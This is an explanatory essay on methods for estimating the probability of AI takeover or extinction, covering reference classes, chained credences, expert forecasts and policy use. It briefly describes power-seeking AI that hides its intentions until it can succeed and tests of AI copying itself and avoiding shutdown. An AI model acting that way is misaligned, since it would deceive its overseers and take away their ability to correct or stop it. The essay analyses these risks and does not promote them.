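No AI system has taken power from humanity or killed a large part of it, so a model that adjusts a historical rate has no rate to start from. Analysts who want a probability have to find a substitute. Some have used the frequencies of events that resemble an AI takeover. Others have split the catastrophe into steps and multiplied their credences in each step, or have asked experts to estimate the probability.

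### Borrowed base rates

In 2023, Zachary Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected classes of events to which the arrival of superhuman AI might belong. For each class he looked for the frequency of extinction or serious failure, the share of resources that a newcomer took over, or both. These are his ranges for the first 50 years of superhuman AI, with his weighted averages in brackets:

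| Class | What he counted | Extinction or serious failure | Share of resources under AI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | Extinctions of other species; land and biomass taken | 0–67% (6.7%) | 0–50% (6%) |
| Known threats to humanity | Estimates for asteroids, supernovae, bioweapons and others | 0–0.06% (0.005%) | |
| Governments and companies | Spending, staff and assets | | 5–50% (20%) |
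| Earlier inventions | Threatening or major inventions | 0.6–6.3% (3.9%) | 1–18% (14%) |
| AI systems so far | Serious incidents; work that AI could automate | 0–0.1% (0.07%) | 34–69% (31%) |
| Consumer products | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 0–59% (2.3%) | |

The prior in the first row comes from a count of extinctions. About half of all megafauna (large animal) species went extinct soon after humans arrived. If superhuman AI is to us as we were to them, the prior for human extinction is 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The average rate is 6.25% across the great apes and 0.11% across about 450 species of primate. All three estimates use the same extinctions, so the 450-fold difference between the highest and lowest comes entirely from the choice of reference class.

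He also had to convert timescales, because humans took thousands of years to do this damage. Almost none of it would happen within 50 years if AI moves at the same speed, but all of it could if the damage depends on the amount of computation instead. For resources, he weighted the two assumptions equally, so an eventual maximum of 100% became 50% in the table.

For inventions, he used a beta prior. No invention has caused human extinction, so a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior gives the next threatening invention a probability of

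0.5 / (n + 1)

after n earlier ones. His lowest figure, 0.61%, corresponds to 81 earlier inventions, and his highest, 6.33%, to about seven. He had counted both individual inventions and broader categories. The prior matters as much as the count. With the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the same two records would give 1.2% and 11%.

Freitas-Groff's overall range for the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. For AI control over present human resources, his range is 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. He expected total existential risk, which includes permanent loss of control without extinction, to fall between the two ranges.

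Most of the classes behind the 5% to 60% range measure a share, such as the share of land that humans use, so the range is not the probability of a takeover. The class of inventions instead measures the probability that a major invention transforms society, which Freitas-Groff acknowledged is quite different. An expected share of 20% could mean that AI will certainly control a fifth of the world's resources, about as much as organisations do in his third row, or that there is a one in five chance that AI will control everything.

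The averages are also rough. The average for AI's share of the economy, 30.5%, is lower than every figure that went into it, so the weights can't have added up to 1.

Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep proposing classes that suit it. Freitas-Groff replied that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. The more weight people give to the human effect on other animals, for example, the more worried they should be about AI. The exercise doesn't settle how much weight that comparison deserves.

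### Why survivors find a clean record

The estimate for inventions relies on a history without human extinction. Historians could only find such a history, because extinction would have left nobody to record it.

Imagine 1,000 planets whose civilisations each face a 50% chance of extinction every century, and 1,000 more where the chance is 0.1%. After ten centuries, about one civilisation survives in the dangerous group and about 990 in the safe group. Historians on all the surviving planets find the same record of ten centuries without extinction. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, they would all put the risk for the next century at about 4.5%, which is about one-eleventh of the true risk on the dangerous planet.

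The absence of human extinction from the historical record reflects an *observation selection effect*. Given that someone is alive to read the record, the probability that it contains no extinction is 1, however dangerous the world is. The likelihood ratio between a dangerous world and a safe one is therefore also 1, so the absence of extinction alone is not evidence for either.

A survivor who knew about all 2,000 planets could still conclude that she probably lives on a safe one, because 990 of the 991 survivors do. We know of only one inhabited planet, and philosophers disagree about whether our own existence should count as evidence in a similar way.

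Freitas-Groff notes that the selection effect is strongest for long-term natural risks and weaker for recent man-made ones, which have had little time to remove observers. Suppose nuclear weapons had carried a 0.1% annual risk of extinction for 80 years. About 92% of possible histories would still have survivors, so selection would distort the record very little. But even without selection, such a short record would be weak evidence about the risk, because survival would be only 1.08 times as probable if the risk had been zero.

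Survivors can learn more from events their existence didn't depend on, such as the extinction of other species or disasters that killed only some people. If inventions often caused extinction, we might expect our history to include several that killed a tenth or half of humanity.

### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Asteroids are the best case for this approach. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) reject numerical estimates of existential risk from AI but accept them for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

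Some analysts have extended the method to human attacks by assuming a *power law*, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. If that factor is 5, about 1 in 67,000 of the attacks that kill at least 1,000 people would kill 8 billion. If it is 4, the figure is about 1 in 14,000. A small error in the factor therefore has a large effect on estimates for the deadliest attacks. Freitas-Groff used one power-law estimate in which a bioterror attack had about a 1 in 90,000 chance of killing everyone.

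Forecasters now ask about smaller AI disasters partly for this reason. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) points out that people can observe losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and might learn about larger risks from them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, was 70%.

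However, the trend in accidents might not extend to a takeover. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a reason to expect fewer small incidents as AI systems become more capable, whether or not they are safer. A more capable system can better predict which attempts to gain power people would detect and stop. It might then behave well until it could succeed, in which case extrapolating from its record of few incidents would underestimate the risk.

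### Multiplying conditional credences

Carlsmith took a different approach and split the catastrophe into six steps. They concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or political strategy, and that also make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. The last column is the product so far:

| Step, by 2070 | Credence if the earlier steps are true | Product |
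|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
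| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith described these credences as subjective and unstable. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He released the report in April 2021, and by May 2022 his overall estimate was above 10%.

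Class frequencies could inform some of the steps. For the first, a forecaster can check how accurate earlier predictions about AI progress were. For the fourth, she can use tests and incident records, but these don't directly give her a probability. Even if she knew what share of models tend to seek power, the chance that at least one deployed model does would depend on whether the models share the tendency, as in the example of the ten companies that each trained one model. She would also need to estimate the chance that the tendency leads to a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth step has no past cases to count, and the sixth is partly a judgement about what makes the future valuable.

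As with the steps in a ransomware attack, multiplying the credences is valid only if each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Carlsmith warned that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened and may treat the steps as less closely related than they are.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that his 40%, 65% and 40% for steps three to five were really unconditional averages over two equally likely worlds. In one, control is difficult and the three probabilities are 70%, 90% and 65%. In the other, it is easy and they are 10%, 40% and 15%. Each pair averages to his figure, but the three steps now tend to be true together:

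| Relation between steps three to five | All three true | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 5.1% |
| Two equally likely worlds | 21% | 10.3% |
| As closely linked as possible | 40% | 20% |

The last row uses the probability of the least likely of the three steps and treats the other two as certain if that step is true. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which multiplied the probabilities of many steps to reach 0.4%, recommends this adjustment for readers who think several steps are nearly the same event. Dependence between steps can also lower the result. If a trillion-dollar disaster (step four) alarmed governments into effective action, step five would become less likely.

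The number of steps also affects the estimate. Someone unwilling to go above 90% for any step will get at most 35% from ten steps and 12% from twenty, even if every step is nearly certain. Carlsmith checked for this by reducing his argument to three steps, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, but he had deliberately made the two versions consistent, and he doubted that the check removed much bias.

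In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objected that treating disaster as a chain of steps can bias people towards low estimates. He preferred to ask what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares had a similar concern. If safety requires five independent things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of safety is only 33%. Carlsmith also rewrote his argument in positive terms, but any single favourable step was still enough for safety, so this didn't answer Lifland's objection. Neither framing is wrong, but if they give very different results, at least some of the credences need re-examining.

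A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the total as

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not-C),

where E is an existential outcome and C is a specified AI catastrophe. The second term includes a gradual, permanent loss of human control without any such catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also adds up two paths:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

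Here p₁ is the probability of transformative AI, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. The other two are the probabilities that it isn't aligned with human interests and that, if aligned, it resists correction. With 50% for all four, the first path alone gives 12.5% and the two together give 18.75%. Carlsmith accepted that his 5% was a lower bound because other paths would add to it. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that didn't fit his steps, and he left out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power.

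### Forecasts from experts and superforecasters

Another option is to ask many people for the final probability and let them decide how to reach it. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, according to Rose Hadshar. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

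A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included questions about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 who answered the most general version, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, so neither the median nor the mean represents a consensus.

Results like these depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject a similar question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

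The institute next studied why informed people disagree so much. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics of the risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report both groups' estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which they defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median was initially 0.10% and the concerned group's was 25%. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

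The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the 250-fold gap doesn't measure typical disagreement. Its persistence is more informative, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The two groups' forecasts were closer on other questions. In both groups, the median forecast was a nearly 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in almost all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes over the next thousand years.

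Much of the disagreement was about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also started from different reference classes. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group thought of species that had met a more intelligent one, as in Freitas-Groff's first row.

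Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and might bring the groups' estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They estimated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

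The institute's newer forecasts come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, known as LEAP. In the survey of May and June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In its slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the median forecast of four leading AI models, collected on 10 September:

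| Forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, with no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones. Their definition includes killing a tenth of humanity, which is much less than extinction, but excludes a takeover in which few people die.

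The definition makes an even larger difference in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 272 experts. It defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). LEAP's figure for the same date is 0.3%, but because the definitions differ, the two panels could report these numbers even if they agreed completely about the future.

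AI models are cheap to survey, but their answers may add little to what people have already said. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the researchers' question from 2023 to 241 models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Surveys, experts or forecasters appeared in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect human writing in the training data. If so, pooling them with expert forecasts as if the two were independent would count the same opinions twice.

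### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable", but Harford reports that Hinton also said nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should take the second remark seriously. They argue that a government must justify restrictions on people's freedom, such as limits on the open release of AI models, in a way that reasonable people can accept. A forecaster could try to justify a probability with past frequencies, a theory or personal judgement, but they argue that all of these fail for existential risk from AI. When they reposted their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that newer estimates were no more rigorous than the earlier ones.

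Critics of using past frequencies argue that human extinction caused by AI is too unlike anything in the past, though they accept that this is a matter of degree. The choice of data might change an estimate of car accident risk by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. But they argue that animal extinctions and industrial revolutions provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The 450-fold range in estimates from one set of extinct animals supports their objection when estimating the overall probability of extinction. The objection is weaker for individual steps, since tests can measure how often current models deceive people or evade controls.

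They reject deduction because nobody has a theory of AI development comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts. Carlsmith's six steps don't supply such a theory. The steps help people find out where they disagree, but the probability assigned to each step is still a judgement.

That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster's record on other questions, which might otherwise justify trusting her judgement, can't show whether she exaggerates rare risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another does too but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the better one would need about a hundred million questions to show her advantage reliably on a standard logarithmic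 score.

This result depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects their scores in much the same way, and about 100,000 questions are enough. If all the events have true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. A large exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events and her forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events will happen. Exaggeration can therefore be detected in principle, but few forecasters have answered enough questions about rare events, and skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

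Some recent forecasts of AI progress can be checked against results. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median expert forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems in September 2026, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?". In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured 3.1 hours in May.

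Two results are a small sample, but both suggest that the experts underestimated the speed of progress. That conclusion would justify moving from LEAP's 2% for a catastrophe by 2050 towards the 5% for rapid progress. The results are much less informative about whether people would keep control of such systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record on artificial general intelligence itself. AI systems that make forecasts have the same problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers do not yet know how their performance declines on unusual ones.

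Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it and because a high estimate can signal commitment to a community. They add that a forecaster with a wide range in mind has an incentive to report the upper end, since a very low forecast gets a very bad logarithmic score if the event happens. The first two points are reasonable. The scoring argument is weaker because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, reporting the average of the range gives the best expected score. That average is also the right credence for someone who is unsure of the true risk, as it was for the developer with two hypotheses about M.

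Evidence that high estimates are unreliable doesn't support low ones. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* observed that Carlsmith's 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which also needs support. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. This principle concerns who has to justify a policy and doesn't establish how large the risk is.

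Governments also have to act before anyone can establish the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a measure would prevent a tenth of the risk of a disaster that kills 800 million people, at a cost equivalent to 10,000 lives. The measure is worth taking if the probability of the disaster is above 1 in 8,000. A government can judge whether the risk exceeds that threshold without choosing between 0.1% and 25%. Some of the sceptics in the 2023 study reasoned similarly, and one described even a 1% risk as high.

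Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, since a large enough disaster can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. They prefer policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. One reader agreed but asked whether those policies should also work if the risk is high. The reader also noted that they confidently expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event.

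To compare policies, a government needs the probability of catastrophe with and without each one. Another reader pointed out that a single probability of doom doesn't show which human precautions the forecaster assumed. A forecast of 10% could mean that the danger is modest, or that it is severe but people will probably respond well. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect AI models' forecasts of outcomes under different policies, but Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the questions on which AI forecasters are still unproven.
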